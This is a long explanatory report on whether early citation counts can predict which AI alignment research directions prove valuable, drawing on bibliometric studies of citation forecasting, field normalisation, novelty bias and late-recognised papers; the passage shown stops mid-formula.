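# Can early citation signals predict which alignment research directions pay off?

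## What counts as an early signal, and what counts as paying off

AI alignment research is meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies fund it, and they generally have to choose what to fund years before anyone can tell whether it worked. One of the few numbers they have when they choose is how often other researchers have cited the work.

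Suppose a funder has money for one of two research directions, where a direction is a line of work whose papers share a problem and a method. One is a technique for reading what a neural network represents internally, and its papers have collected 400 citations in 18 months. The other is a mathematical approach to estimating how often a model will misbehave in situations too rare to test, and its papers have collected 30. The citation gap should affect the funder's decision if it is evidence about which direction will do more for safety, but not if it only reflects which topic is popular.

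Real choices of this kind involve more candidates. The Alignment Project, a fund set up by a British government body, received more than 800 applications in its first round. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, assessors judged every submission on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, then shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Citations were not a listed criterion, but they can easily influence how assessors judge a team.

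In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy chose between research directions. The American funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, listed 21 research areas, starred the eight it most wanted to support and marked three with a dagger to show that it set a high bar for them. It admitted that the list leaned towards areas its own evaluators knew. A project under that call would typically run for six months to two years, so a funder could hope to see roughly 18 months of citations before deciding on a renewal. Coefficient Giving later reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it had shortened its grant investigations and made its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million to a new organisation called Resolution.

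### What a citation count records

A citation is one work's acknowledgement of another, usually a mention in the text plus an entry in the reference list. Authors often cite work they haven't drawn on, to fill in background, to lend authority to a claim, or because an earlier paper cited the same thing. Yet anyone who evaluates research by counting citations assumes that each one marks the use of a method or finding from the cited work, as Bornmann and Leibel (2025) argue in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*. They point to a survey in which Teplitskiy and colleagues asked 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 of their citations and found that about 54% had little or no influence on the citing author. If alignment resembles those fields, perhaps 180 of the 400 citations in the example reflect real use, which is still many more than 30.

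Citation counts contain two kinds of error. Noise, in Bornmann and Leibel's terms, is random variation in what authors cite, and it shrinks as citations add up. Bias is a systematic tilt that more citations don't reduce, such as medical researchers' preference for citing statistically significant results.

A paper's citation count also depends on the database. Waltman (2015) compared the main ones in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators*. Web of Science and Scopus cover mostly journals, books and conference proceedings, while Google Scholar also includes theses, technical reports and preprints (papers posted publicly before or without peer review). Analysts also have to decide whether to exclude self-citations, in which authors cite their own earlier work. One study in Waltman's review found that each self-citation seems to bring about 3.65 further citations from other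 people, as an advertisement might, though an earlier and smaller study found no strong evidence of this.

Analysts must also fix a citation window, the period after publication over which they count. An early citation signal is the number of citations a work collects in roughly its first two years, or how fast that number is growing. In a window this short, the month of publication matters. If counting stops at the end of a calendar year, a paper from January has had eleven more months to collect citations than a paper from December. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025), a study of machine-learning papers, left out recent ones because early counts vary so much. Reader counts, social media mentions and votes on research forums are available sooner. *Do altmetric scores reflect article quality?* (2022) compared several of these quicker signals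 with expert ratings of British research. None matched the ratings as well as citations did, but the number of readers who had saved a paper in the reference manager Mendeley came close, and the study recommends it when the window is too short for citations.

Raw citation counts are not comparable across fields or years. Waltman compares a biochemistry paper with 25 citations to a mathematics paper with ten. Biochemistry papers collect about ten times as many citations on average, so the mathematics paper has done better for its field. Field normalisation corrects for both differences by dividing a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. If a field's 2005 papers average 40 citations and its 2010 papers average five, a 2005 paper with 25 citations scores 25/40, or about 0.6, and a 2010 paper with ten scores 10/5, or 2.

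For alignment, the comparison field is hard to choose. An analyst could compare the funder's two directions with all of machine learning, with alignment alone, or with interpretability and learning theory separately, and each choice would give a different ratio. Waltman reports that normalised scores are unstable in this way when analysts define fields more broadly or narrowly. Settling on one field would not remove the problem, because applied and benchmark papers typically collect more citations than theoretical papers of comparable quality, as *ReviewGuard* (2026), a machine-learning study of peer review, notes. This difference probably explains some of the gap between 400 and 30.

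### From early citations to safer AI

Even if early citation counts are perfectly normalised, to predict from them which work will make AI systems safer, the funder has to assume that works with many early citations go on to have many later ones, that works with many later citations have more scientific value, and that work of more scientific value does more to make AI systems safer. Any of these assumptions could be false while the others are true.

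Most of the published evidence is only about whether early citations predict later citations, partly because this is easy to study with databases that supply both counts for millions of papers. Researchers have been making such comparisons for decades.

Testing whether citations reflect scientific value requires someone to judge the papers, which takes a lot of work. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, called this relationship "poorly evidenced" and ran what was then the largest test of it. They used the UK's Research Excellence Framework, a national exercise in which more than 1,000 experts score research from one star to four for originality, significance and rigour. Across 87,739 journal articles, normalised citations correlated positively with expert scores in all 34 fields, from about 0.1 in the weakest to about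 0.5 in the strongest (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlations were highest in physics, chemistry, biology and medicine. Every field had at least one article among its 25 most cited that did not earn the top score.

These figures could be too low or too high. Universities submitted what they thought was their best work, and a correlation usually looks weaker when poor work is left out. But in 11 of the fields, experts could consult citation data when they disagreed, which would make the correlation look stronger. Closer to alignment, *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* found only a weak relationship between citation rates and reviewers' scores at machine-learning conferences. Reviewers are fallible too, so this does not show whether the citations or the scores are wrong.

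Hardly anyone has measured whether scientifically valuable alignment research makes AI safer. Doing so would require an agreed score for how much safer a piece of work made anything, and funders seldom go back to check even simpler things. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) describes independent reassessment of individual projects after the fact as largely absent from research funding. Citations may also undervalue work that makes AI systems safer, because its benefit is an impact on society. Thelwall and colleagues describe research quality as a mixture of rigour, originality, and impact on science or society. They follow Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019), in *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality*, in holding that citations best reflect impact on science and so may undervalue work with other strengths.

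If each quantity depended only on the one before it, and the relationships were linear, the correlations would multiply. With made-up but not outlandish values of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4, the correlation between early citations and safety would be 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.11. The first assumption is doubtful, because developers may adopt a method for being well known, regardless of its scientific value. When Thelwall and colleagues restricted their sample to articles with at least five years of citations instead of two, the correlations with expert scores barely changed. Waiting for later citations may therefore add less information about quality than one would expect, and the weak point is more likely to be later in the chain.

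### What counts as paying off

If the definition of payoff included citations, the inquiry would be circular. The funder wants a lasting contribution to safer AI, which can take four forms.

The most direct sign that a research direction has paid off is use in deployed systems. The standard example is training language models on human feedback so that they follow instructions. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) includes this work among the influential contributions in its review of the safety literature. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh picked those contributions by citation count, so their list isn't evidence that citation counts can be used to identify useful work.

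A direction also pays off if it yields a finding that holds up and that other researchers build on. Citations alone don't establish either, since a citation made to refute a paper also adds to its total. Thelwall and colleagues mention the fraudulent article linking the MMR vaccine to autism and the cold fusion paper as works that became highly cited for bad reasons.

Useful negative results also count as paying off. Resolution, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, aims either to speed up progress towards alignment that people can be more confident in, or "to find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard". A sound demonstration that a popular method cannot work would save other people years of work, but it might also lead people to stop citing the method and, before long, the demonstration itself.

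Finally, a direction can open a new line of work. Citations come closest to measuring this outcome directly, because a line of work consists of researchers building on earlier papers. But a line of work that never produces a method, a solid finding or an instructive failure has not paid off, so this outcome counts only provisionally, on the expectation that one of the others will follow.

Any of these can advance AI capabilities as well as safety. The Alignment Project has funded Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. They want a training process whose results people can predict, and perhaps steer towards safer models. They will also test whether a change to the model's architecture speeds up training and improves performance. If the project succeeds, some researchers citing it will want the predictability and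 others will just want the speed, and the citation count won't distinguish between them. Funders disagree about how much the second use should weigh against the first, but a funder who ignores it will overrate work that is useful to everybody.

### Papers, directions and what a grant adds

Most citation studies forecast how single papers will fare, while the funder in the example is choosing between directions. Directions may be easier to forecast, because averaging over many papers cancels out the random part of citing behaviour. Thelwall and colleagues point out that this averaging raises the correlation between citations and quality, and that earlier studies often found values of 0.7 or 0.8 across whole university departments.

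Averaging citation counts across a direction's papers reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove the bias from the topic's popularity, which raises all the counts together. A total is worse than an average because it also grows with the number of papers, and researchers in a crowded area have many colleagues to cite them. Citation counts are very uneven, so one famous paper can raise the average for a direction in which nothing else has worked. An average can also hide the single result that gives a direction all its value. A forecast that works well for papers may therefore work poorly for directions, and funders can't assume that accuracy figures for one apply to the other.

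Popularity creates a further difficulty, because a grant is worth only the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened anyway. Suppose a much-cited direction will produce ten units of value with the grant and nine without, since other funders are already paying for it, while a little-cited one will produce three units with the grant and one without. The grant should go to the little-cited direction, where it adds two units instead of one, even though the much-cited direction produces far more value overall. Some funders write this into their rules. The Challenge Fund, as described in the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Open Philanthropy's 2025 call similarly asked for ways of finding the features inside a network that went beyond sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into interpretable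 parts and were the most widely studied approach at the time. But a direction may also be short of money because people who looked at it closely thought it would fail.

It is less obvious how strictly to apply the test. In 2020, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt disagreed about this with the compilers of a bibliographic database of research on the safety of transformative AI. The compilers were inclined to leave out several well-known papers on making neural networks robust and on verifying their behaviour mathematically. They thought the work would have happened even if nobody had been worried about transformative AI, though they didn't doubt its quality. Steinhardt, who had co-written related work and said openly that he was biased, agreed that one should be less excited about a paper that was about to appear anyway, but thought the compilers' standard was too strict. He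 conceded that similar papers would probably have come out within three years, but argued that this standard would also exclude most of the papers already in the database from large safety-minded groups.

Steinhardt gave neural network verification as an example. Two early papers had shown promising ways to verify networks, and many other researchers were extending them. He suspected that if a small safety organisation had worked on the same problem and failed to interest academics, the database would have included its papers, which meant that success with a wider audience was counting against the work. One of the compilers replied that in that case the unsuccessful papers should not have been included either.

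Neither side disputed that the early papers had brought the results forward, perhaps by up to three years. The value of that gain depends on how soon people need the results. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. For a funder who shares that expectation, three years is a large part of the time available.

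## What large citation records show about predicting later citations

A funder who looks at citation counts after 18 months is relying, first of all, on early citations to predict later ones.

*Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact using early citations* (Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo, 2025) covers 293,538 publications from 2010 to 2012 with at least one author in Italy. It compares each paper's early impact with its impact 11 years after publication, using citation counts normalised by field and year. The correlation was 0.39 for citations from the publication year alone and 0.72 for citations up to two years after it. *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (Stegehuis, Litvak and Waltman, 2015) cites a similar result from J. Wang's analysis of all Web of Science publications from 1980. The rank correlation with the 31-year citation count was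 0.266 in year one and 0.756 in year three.

If citation counts followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.72 would mean that the paper with more citations at year two also had more at year 11 in about 75% of randomly chosen pairs. A correlation of 0.39 would mean about 63%, against 50% by chance. These are rough translations because real citation counts are much more skewed than a bell curve, but waiting a second year clearly improves the prediction a lot.

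The 0.72 correlation is partly due to the 11-year total including the first two years' citations. If a paper's later citations were unrelated to its early ones and varied three times as much from paper to paper, the early count would still correlate with the total at about 0.32. In J. Wang's data, the correlation reaches 1 in year 31, when the two counts are the same. The correlation between early citations and those a paper has yet to receive must be lower than 0.72, though still well above zero.

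### Why the regressions look better than the correlations

Abramo and colleagues also fitted regressions that combined early citations with Mendeley reader counts, the journal's impact factor (its average citations per recent paper), the number of authors and several other features. Their reported R², the share of the variation in long-term impact that the model accounts for, rises from 0.758 with data from the publication year to 0.900 at year two and 0.975 at year six. Squaring the raw correlations gives a comparable share of only 0.15 for the publication year and 0.52 for year two.

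The extra predictors explain little of this gap. With only early citations and the paper's field in the model, R² is already 0.665 in the publication year and 0.892 at year two. The regressions' use of logarithms and 247 field indicators does more than the extra predictors to raise R². Logarithms stop a few very large counts from dominating (one paper in the sample had 310 times the average impact), and the indicators account for differences between fields that remain after normalisation.

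A third reason is probably the way R² was calculated. R² normally measures how much better a model does than guessing the average for every paper. The regression equations here have no constant term, which matches the reported degrees of freedom (293,538 papers minus 12 predictors and 247 field indicators is 293,279). For such a regression, statistical software usually compares the model with a guess of zero, which is much easier to beat. Suppose three papers have logged impacts of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and a useless model predicts 0.5 for each. Its R² is 0 when compared with guessing the average, but 0.97 when compared with guessing zero. So a funder shouldn't read 0.975, or even 0.758, as the share of differences between papers that early data can explain, and the raw correlations are a safer guide.

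In the regressions for the publication year, the coefficient on Mendeley readership (0.278) is slightly larger than the one on citations (0.243). By year two, the readership coefficient has fallen to 0.187 while the citation coefficient has risen to 0.717, and by year six the readership coefficient is down to 0.070. This makes sense because people save a paper before they have had time to write and publish one that cites it. Reader counts are therefore useful for a decision in the first year, but add little to citation counts by 18 months or two years.

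### Forecasting a range

Stegehuis and colleagues predict a distribution of possible citation counts for each paper, because any single forecast will often be far off. For 56,207 physics papers from 1984, they used the journal's impact factor and the paper's citations through the end of 1985 as predictors. They predicted only the citations received from 1986 to 2013, so the early citations don't count towards the outcome.

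Their method, quantile regression, estimates thresholds in the distribution. The 0.80 quantile, for instance, is the number of later citations that 80% of similar papers do not exceed. Each quantile has its own equation:

later citations = C × (impact factor)^β × (early citations + 0.5)^γ

The 0.5 keeps papers without early citations from getting a forecast of zero. A funder using this model could get a median forecast and a figure that only one similar paper in 20 would exceed. The model fitted better with both predictors than with either alone. Stegehuis and colleagues left out features such as page counts, because authors could inflate them, and authors' past citations, because earlier success would then guarantee a good forecast.

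Both exponents, β and γ, shrink towards the top of the distribution. Early citations and the journal therefore matter less for the later citations of the most successful papers than for those of a typical paper. This makes them less useful to a funder, who mostly cares about the rare big success.

Another problem with the model was that it underestimated citations to newer papers. The researchers fitted it to physics papers from 1990 and applied it to papers from 2000, predicting ten years ahead in both cases. Half of the newer papers should have fallen below their predicted median, but only about 43% did. Reference lists had grown longer, so papers were collecting more citations. Dividing every count by the average for its year fixed the problem. The forecast then gives a paper's standing relative to the average paper of its year, which is enough for comparing candidates. But a forecast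 of raw citations based on older papers would probably be too low in any fast-growing field.

Early citations also predict later ones better in some disciplines than in others. Stegehuis and colleagues compared physics, chemistry and biology and found first-year citations most informative in physics. They also cite a comparison of Italian universities (Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa, 2010) in which rankings by journal impact factor predicted longer-term citation rankings better than early citations did in mathematics and computer science, the disciplines closest to alignment.

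### A model of how citations accumulate

Two papers with the same early citation count can go on to receive very different numbers of citations. *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (Wang, Song and Barabási, 2013) explains how, using a model with three components that was developed on 463,348 papers from the Physical Review journals.

Wang, Song and Barabási model a paper's citations using three factors. The first is cumulative advantage. A paper with many citations is more visible, so its chance of gaining another is proportional to the number it already has. The second is ageing. A paper's novelty fades as later work absorbs its ideas, and the model describes this with a log-normal curve, which rises to a peak and then declines slowly. The third is fitness, which represents how strongly the research community responds to a paper. They infer fitness from the citations and don't try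 to measure intrinsic value, so a fashionable paper and an important one can have the same fitness.

Putting these together, the rate at which a paper gains citations at age t is

λ × (c + m) × P(t)

where λ is the paper's relative fitness, c is its citations so far and P(t) is the ageing curve. The constant m is the average length of a reference list, which Wang, Song and Barabási set to 30. In this expression it works as a head start, without which a paper with no citations could never get its first. Adding up the rate from publication to time t gives the total so far:

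c(t) = m(exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as the paper ages. The parameter μ sets how late the rise happens, and σ sets how gradual it is. As Φ approaches 1, the formula approaches the paper's lifetime total, m(exp(λ) − 1). This total doesn't depend on μ or σ, so in this model only fitness determines how many citations a paper ends up with.

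Two papers with different λ and μ can have the same citation count at year two. Suppose both have σ = 1, with t in years, and that paper A has λ = 1 and μ = 0.69, while paper B has λ = 3 and μ = 1.66. At year two, ln t is about 0.69. For paper A, the expression inside Φ is 0, so Φ is 0.5 and the count is 30(exp(0.5) − 1), or about 19. For paper B, the expression is −0.97 and Φ is only about one sixth, but λ is three times as large, so the exponent is again about 0.5 and the count is again about 19.

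| Years since publication | Citations, paper A | Citations, paper B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | about 19 | about 19 |
| 5 | 38 | 97 |
| 10 | 47 | 246 |
| Lifetime | 52 | 573 |

Paper A is modest but gets noticed quickly, so after one year it has more citations than paper B, which is much stronger but takes longer to get noticed.

The growth rate helps a little. Between the first and second anniversaries, paper A gains about 11 citations and paper B about 15, so the trend points the right way. But counts this small fluctuate by chance. If citations arrive independently and at random, the difference between the two papers' yearly counts has a standard deviation of about five, more than the gap of four. The difference in trend would be visible across groups of such papers but often not between just two.

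The same thing happens with real papers. When Wang, Song and Barabási selected papers with equal counts at year two, the counts spread further apart over time. When they selected papers with a fitness of about 1 from three very different journals, the counts converged over 20 years towards the predicted lifetime total of 51.5. Fitness would therefore be a better basis for selection, but estimating it takes more citation history than a funder has at year two.

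Who cites a paper early may also help predict its later citations. *Understanding the Impact of Early Citers on Long-Term Scientific Impact* (Singh, Pal and colleagues, 2017) examined 949,336 computer science papers with at least one citation in their first two years. Among papers whose early citers were mostly prolific authors, those with more prolific citers tended to receive fewer later citations. In one pair of papers with 13 early citations each, the one with less prolific citers later received 79 citations and the other 34. Singh and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how large the typical difference is.

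They suggest that a well-known author who cites a new paper draws attention away from it, because later researchers cite the well-known author's paper instead. Alternatively, prolific authors may gather in fast-moving areas, where all papers stop being cited sooner. Either way, early interest from famous researchers may be a worse sign than a funder would assume.

### How well the model forecasts

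Wang, Song and Barabási tested their model on Physical Review papers from the 1960s. They estimated λ, μ and σ from each paper's first five years of citations, then forecast a range for its total citations 30 years after publication. The true count fell within that range for 93.5% of the papers.

The 93.5% depends on the width of the ranges, which extended about two standard deviations either side of the most likely value. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range like that should contain the true value about 95% of the time, however large the standard deviation is. A forecast that tomorrow's temperature will be between −10 and 35 degrees will also nearly always be right. So the 93.5% is evidence that the model estimates its uncertainty accurately, which is useful, but it doesn't mean that the forecasts are precise enough to choose between papers.

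The comparison with other models is better evidence. Wang, Song and Barabási fitted three standard growth curves (the logistic, Bass and Gompertz models) to the same papers. Each curve underestimated citations at year 30 by at least two standard deviations for more than half of the papers, mainly because citations tail off more slowly than these curves allow. But this is an easy test, because the three curves suit citation data poorly. A more natural comparison for a funder is with the simplest method, which is to assume that the papers with the most citations now will have the most later.

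Wang, Mei and Hicks made that comparison in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (*Science*, 2014). They repeated the analysis and reported that the model predicted worse than short-term citations alone. For 14.75% of papers, the fit produced absurd parameters, with μ above 5 and λ above 10. With time in years, a μ of 5 means a paper takes about 150 years to collect the bulk of its citations, and a λ of 10 implies a lifetime total of more than 660,000 citations.

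This could happen because a low λ with a low μ can produce almost the same early citation counts as a high λ with a high μ, as papers A and B show. When the early years are noisy, the fitting procedure may give high values for both and so predict an enormous number of citations, most of them still to come.

The model's developers replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014). They attributed the errors to overfitting, in which the procedure fits noise in the early counts. They said this is prevented by standard regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values unless the data strongly support them. They added that the model can flag papers at risk of such errors, and that it outperforms the simple method with or without regularisation.

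The two sides disagree on that last point. The choice of error measure may be part of the reason, since a few forecasts in the hundreds of thousands would greatly inflate the average error but barely change the median. Neither side's result helps a funder much when funding decisions are usually made. The test used five years of citations, and with only 18 months it would be even harder to distinguish papers that gain citations quickly but end with modest totals from those that start slowly and end with high ones. A funder has little reason to prefer a more elaborate model to the plain early count unless the model has beaten that count on recent papers from the same field.

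### From papers to research directions

Far fewer people have tried to forecast whole research directions. One approach uses technical terms as stand-ins. In *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features*, McKeown, Daume and colleagues (2016) built a system to predict which of 5,923 terms would become more prominent. They trained it on information up to 2003 and forecast each of the next four years. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the work.

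Their measure of prominence rises with relative growth. The score is (1 − r/f)(1 − 1/f), where r is a weighted average of how many papers in *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* mentioned the term each year up to 2003, and f is the same average at the later date. If the term has not grown, the score is zero. A term that goes from 5 papers a year to 20 scores 0.75 × 0.95, or about 0.71. One that goes from 1 to 4 has grown by the same factor but scores only 0.56, because the second part of the formula lowers scores based on small counts, which are less reliable. "MicroRNA" reached 0.905 by 2007, while "rewiring" reached 0.145.

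The best version of the system, which used features from the full text of papers, had a correlation of 0.393 with the true scores for 2007. A version limited to metadata such as authors, venues and citations had a correlation of 0.316. Within the metadata, trends in the number of papers, authors, institutions and venues using a term were more useful than the structure of the citation network. When each group of features was tested alone for 2006, the correlations were 0.293 for those trends and 0.147 for the network, although the growth of a term's citation count was one of the better single features. A funder might learn more from how many separate groups have taken up an idea than from how often its papers are cited.

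The other approach sorts the whole literature into clusters of papers that cite one another. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, tried to predict which of about 100,000 such clusters would grow exceptionally over three years. They defined exceptional growth as a rise of at least 8% a year in a cluster's share of the world's publications, measured from its previous peak. Only about one in 20 clusters with at least 20 papers a year meets this threshold.

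Four indicators went into their forecast:

- how recently the cluster's share of publications had peaked
- how recent its papers were
- whether its authors had begun to cite newer work
- how many of its papers had appeared in 250 leading journals

None of these, and none of the ten candidate indicators, is a count of the citations that the cluster's papers had received. The study is therefore evidence that cluster growth is partly predictable, but not that early citations predict it.

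The benchmark for the method comes from forecasts of major storms three days ahead, where about a third of the warnings are correct and about half of the storms get a warning. In computing, 172 of 3,261 clusters grew exceptionally after 2014. The method flagged about 258 clusters and was right about 111 of them, so 42.9% of its forecasts were correct and it caught 64.5% of the cases. Picking clusters at random would have been right about 5% of the time. Eight of the method's ten most confident computing forecasts came true, including those for software-defined networks and the internet of things.

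These figures slightly overstate how well the method predicts. The researchers set the number of warnings at 1.5 times the number of clusters that grew, which a real forecaster would not know in advance. They also estimated the weights on the four indicators partly from the 2014 outcomes, though with so few weights and so many clusters this can't have improved the results much.

Most of the method's success seems to come from momentum. Of the larger clusters whose share was at its peak in the year of the forecast, 18% went on to exceptional growth. Of the 13,150 that had peaked more than five years earlier, 4 did. Momentum helps find directions that are already taking off, but not ones that have yet to start. It also fades, and Klavans and colleagues doubt that their method would work more than about five years ahead. The later *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional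 Growth in Research"* (Boyack and Klavans, 2022) tracks growth over three and four years.

Clusters can also correspond poorly to the research directions that funders care about. Toner and Acharya (2022), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looked for safety research in a map of this kind for *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They found eight relevant clusters containing 15,197 papers. The largest, with 4,406, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A narrower line of work could easily go unnoticed in a cluster of that size. Before they published, an update to the map replaced their original clusters, although each had a fairly close match in the new version. Someone who forecasts a cluster's growth may therefore find, three years later, that the cluster itself has changed,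 which makes the forecast harder to check.

This evidence doesn't show that directions are easier to forecast than papers. The year-two figure is higher for papers (0.72) than for terms (0.39), but the comparison is unfair because the studies of papers predict a total that includes the citations already received, while the studies of terms and clusters predict growth, which is harder. A fair test would forecast the same outcome over the same period for papers and directions.

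Early citations may predict later citations better for research directions than for individual papers. Adams (2005), cited by Stegehuis and colleagues, studied 1993 publications in six fields and concluded that early counts can predict later ones across large samples but not for individual papers. Averaging over many papers cancels out chance, as it does with citations and quality. Yet Stegehuis and colleagues warn that a method that is accurate for single papers may give biased results for a whole body of work, as a pair of medical and biological journals illustrates.

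Between about 1998 and 2008, the impact factor of *Cell* fell from 38.7 to around 30, while that of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 28.7 to about 50. An impact factor is an average over hundreds of papers, so chance does not explain these changes. Wang, Song and Barabási applied their model to both journals and estimated that the lifetime citations of a typical *Cell* paper had risen, from 366 for papers from 1996 to 573 for those from 2005. But the later papers took about four years to collect the bulk of their citations, up from 2.4, so fewer citations arrived in time to count toward the impact factor. If these model estimates are roughly right, the impact factor of *Cell* fell while the lifetime citations of its papers rose. A funder who used early citations to compare a fast experimental direction with a slow theoretical one could similarly underrate the slow one, even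 when averaging over many papers.

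## Work whose importance was recognised late

Early citation counts are a poor guide to the importance of some papers. This matters most to a funder if the counts are consistently too low for one kind of work. The usual worry is about work that departs from what its field has been doing.

### Novel papers in short and long citation windows

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, tested for a bias against novel research using 661,643 research articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. They treat research as combining existing knowledge, so they searched each article's reference list for pairs of journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together. Each new pair adds 1 − s to the article's novelty score, where s is the similarity between the two journals' citation patterns. A pair adds a full point if the two journals have never been cited alongside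 the same third journal, and almost nothing if they are often cited alongside the same ones. To leave out trivial pairs, they ignored the less-cited half of all journals and counted a pair only if another paper reused it within three years.

Their example is a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann on imaging brain tissue. A microscope scans the surface of a tissue block, a blade shaves off a thin slice, and the microscope scans the next layer. The paper cites 19 journals, which makes 171 possible pairs. Nine of those pairs were new, which gave the paper a score of 5.79, in the top 1% of its field. The paper did not join the most-cited 1% of biology papers until 2012.

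About 89% of the articles contained no new pair and scored zero. Wang and colleagues called an article highly novel if it scored in the top 1% of its field, and moderately novel if it scored above zero but below the top 1%. After 15 years, highly novel articles had 57% higher odds than articles scoring zero of being among the most-cited 1% in their field, and moderately novel ones had 13% higher odds. These figures are adjusted for field, number of references and number of authors. About 16 in 1,000 highly novel articles became top-cited, compared with about 10 in 1,000 similar articles that scored zero. Highly novel articles also had 15% higher odds of ending up in the least-cited tenth instead of the middle.

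The summary of an earlier version on VoxEU gives 40% instead of 57%. That figure covers 14 years, and it is a regression coefficient of 0.398 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to 49% higher odds. The 2016 version by Wang and colleagues also reports coefficients for every citation window from one to 14 years. Converted in the same way, they show how the comparison changes:

| Citation window | Odds of being in the top 1%, highly novel | Odds of being in the top 1%, moderately novel |
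|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 31% lower | 24% lower |
| 2 years | 24% lower | 17% lower |
| 3 years | no clear difference | 11% lower |
| 4 years | 15% higher | 8% lower |
| 9 years | 36% higher | 6% higher |
| 14 years | 49% higher | 12% higher |

The two-year window covers 2001 and 2002, so an article published in the middle of 2001 had 18 months to collect citations, the same as the papers in the funder's example. At that point, highly novel articles are under-represented in the most-cited 1%, but they are over-represented there later. Moderately novel articles need nine years to show a clear advantage.

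This bias is fairly small and can't explain most of the errors in predictions based on early citation counts. Highly novel articles are only 1% of the total, so even with 57% higher odds of reaching the top 1%, they make up less than 2% of the articles that do. Most eventual successes made no new combination of journals.

The late citations come mostly from other fields. Highly novel articles had 95% higher odds than ordinary ones of being among the most cited by other fields, but no clear advantage in their own field, where moderately novel articles had about 10% lower odds than ordinary ones. Citations from other fields also arrive later for all articles. An article's own field supplied more citations each year for the first seven years, and other fields supplied more after that. A funder looking at citations after 18 months therefore mostly sees those from the article's own field.

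Journal prestige doesn't correct the bias. Highly novel articles appeared in journals with impact factors 17% lower than those of comparable articles, and even the ones in leading journals were cited late. A forecast that combines early citations with the journal's impact factor, as Stegehuis and colleagues' does, would probably underrate such articles on both measures.

### Whether the measure captures novelty

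Other researchers have since questioned whether new journal pairs are a sign of novelty. Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020), in *New and atypical combinations*, tested the measure on physics papers, using the subject codes of the cited papers instead of their journals. They also made a version of the data with randomly shuffled references, keeping each paper's year, field, number of references and number of citations. Shuffled references carry no information about a paper's content, so if the score captures something real about papers, its relationship with later citations should change when it is calculated from them.

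They found no significant change. In their regression, the link between the score and citation counts was weaker with the real references than with the shuffled ones, but the difference was within the margin of error. They concluded that the score mostly reflects the structure of the citation network.

They also calculated scores for 61 papers that physicists regard as breakthroughs, because they were connected with a Nobel Prize or because the American Physical Society had named them milestones. Forty-four of them scored zero. The papers on giant magnetoresistance, the effect that made much denser hard disks possible, did not rank among the most novel of their year.

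One reason for such misses is that a reference list shows which pieces of knowledge a paper combines but not how. Fontana and colleagues compare this to carbon, which forms diamond or graphite depending on how its atoms are arranged. The measure can also give a high score for the wrong reason, since any new journal creates new pairs, even with journals in its own discipline. This may have affected the brain-imaging paper, whose nine new pairs all involve *Nature Materials*, launched only two years earlier.

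Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, compared the score with labels, such as "new finding" or "technical advance", that biologists and medical researchers gave papers for the recommendation service F1000Prime. Across 23,206 papers, each standard deviation increase in the score was associated with about 4% fewer "new finding" labels. An older measure, based on how rare the journal pairs are rather than whether they are new, matched the experts' labels much better. Bornmann and colleagues recommend the older measure and question the newer one. All these papers had already impressed at least one expert, which may have hidden a relationship that exists among papers in general. Fontana and colleagues are sceptical of the older measure too, because in their data it is almost indistinguishable from a measure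 of how interdisciplinary a paper is.

*Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) used a language model, rather than reference lists, to sort 15,322 articles from *Nature Communications* by whether their theory, method or results were new. Articles with only new results collected more citations than articles that were new in all three ways. This fits the idea that citations undervalue more thorough novelty, but it would also happen if ambitious articles were less useful to other researchers.

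None of this criticism concerns the timing of citations. About 96% of the new pairs that Wang and colleagues found joined journals from different disciplines, so their result may be better described as a finding about interdisciplinary work. Such work tends to be cited late and from outside its own field, whether or not it is especially original. The mathematical direction in the funder's example could well be interdisciplinary, since it applies probability theory to the behaviour of neural networks.

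### How common late recognition is

In 2004 the citation researcher Anthony van Raan coined the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that attracts little attention for years and then a great deal. He and others counted such papers by setting thresholds for how long the quiet period must last and how many citations must follow it, and the counts depended heavily on those thresholds.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the thresholds with a score for every paper, the beauty coefficient B. Let c(t) be the number of citations a paper receives at age t, and let p be the age at which its yearly citations peak. Draw a straight line from the count in the year of publication to the count in the peak year:

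ℓ(t) = c(0) + (c(p) − c(0)) × t/p

B adds up how far the paper falls short of this line each year, and divides each shortfall by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none):

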